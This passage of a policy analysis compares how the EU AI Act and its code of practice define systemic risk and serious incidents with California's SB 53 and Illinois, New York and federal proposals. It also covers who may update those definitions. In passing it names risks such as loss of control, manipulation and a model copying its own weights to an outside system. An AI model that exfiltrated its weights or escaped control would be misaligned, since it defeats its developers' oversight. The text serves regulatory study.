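The European Union's AI Act, which is law, uses the term "systemic risk" and sets no threshold in deaths or dollars. The risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models and able to spread at scale through the businesses and products that use them. It must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of a model's reach or because of its actual or reasonably foreseeable effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or "society as a whole". The law presumes that a model has capabilities at this level if its training took more than 10^25 operations, the same figure as in AB 1.

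Several harms that fail SB 53's tests could qualify. Sixty frauds of $20 million each don't have to form a single incident to count. A software failure that stops hospitals from working can count even if it damages no property. A model that swings an election with false stories affects fundamental rights and society, so no one has to prove injury. A gradual loss of human influence might also qualify, since it would spread widely and depend on very capable models.

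The Act's introductory recitals, which guide interpretation but impose no duties, mention some of the dangers people fear from more advanced AI, including models that copy themselves or train other models, and events that set off a chain reaction affecting a whole city. Self-improvement therefore fits more easily within the European definition than within SB 53's, although the Act sets no threshold for how much automated research is too much.

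The European definition is narrower than SB 53's in one respect, because it requires a significant impact on the EU market, while SB 53 covers victims anywhere. If a model helped someone release a pathogen that killed thousands of people in Brazil and never reached Europe, the deaths would pass SB 53's size test, but a developer could argue that they fell outside the European definition. In practice, a developer could rarely predict that a pathogen would stay in one country.

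The broad wording creates uncertainty because almost any serious social problem could affect "society as a whole", and a developer can't run a test for that. The EU's code of practice, a voluntary document that companies can use to show compliance, addresses this by naming four risks that every signatory must assess: CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, considering features such as how fast the harm would spread and how hard it would be to reverse.

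Three of the four named risks closely match SB 53's routes, so manipulation is the main addition in day-to-day work. That may explain why OpenAI could write one framework for both California and the EU. A company that follows the code will probably spend most of its effort on the four named risks, which it knows how to test for, and much less on diffuse dangers such as the decline of human influence. The EU law's broad definition leaves room to add dangers later, but it doesn't provide ways to measure them.

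Some companies objected even to the narrower code. Meta refused to sign it in July 2025, saying that it created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Defenders of the code can reply that the uncertainty comes mainly from the Act, and that the code reduces it by naming four risks.

The European rules also set a much lower threshold for serious incidents than for systemic risk. Under the Act, a serious incident can be the death of one person, serious harm to someone's health, or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The code adds serious cybersecurity breaches, including a model copying its own weights to an outside system, which signatories must report within five days. A developer that signed the code would therefore have to report some cases of such copying that SB 53 doesn't require anyone to report.

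The EU's AI Act doesn't apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it would do little about the lawful killing that SB 53 also excludes.

### Who can update the definition

Any of these definitions could become outdated, and the laws differ in who has to check for this. SB 53's yearly review covers which models and developers the law regulates, but not what counts as a catastrophe. If the Department of Technology concluded that self-improvement had become the main danger, it would have no duty to say so in that review. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) criticises the law because it "lacks updateability".

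Illinois gives its officials a broader task. By 1 January 2029 and each year after, its emergency management agency must report any updates to the law that it recommends. These can include changes to the definition of catastrophic risk, but the agency can't make them itself. New York's annual report has a similar scope.

The FRONTIER Act would let a federal official raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending by regulation, but not lower them. Raising them would make sense if cheaper hardware brought too many harmless models under the law. But if better training methods made dangerous models cheaper to train, the official couldn't lower the thresholds to cover them. The European Commission can raise or lower its threshold of 10^25 operations without new legislation.

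One reasonable argument for leaving the list of catastrophes to elected legislators is that an official who could add to it might turn a law about nerve agents and cyberattacks into one about unemployment, with little warning to companies. But legislators would make better decisions if someone had to tell them when the list was out of date. California's AB 1 was prompted by a summer of hacks and a special review ordered by the governor, not by the yearly review that SB 53 had set up.
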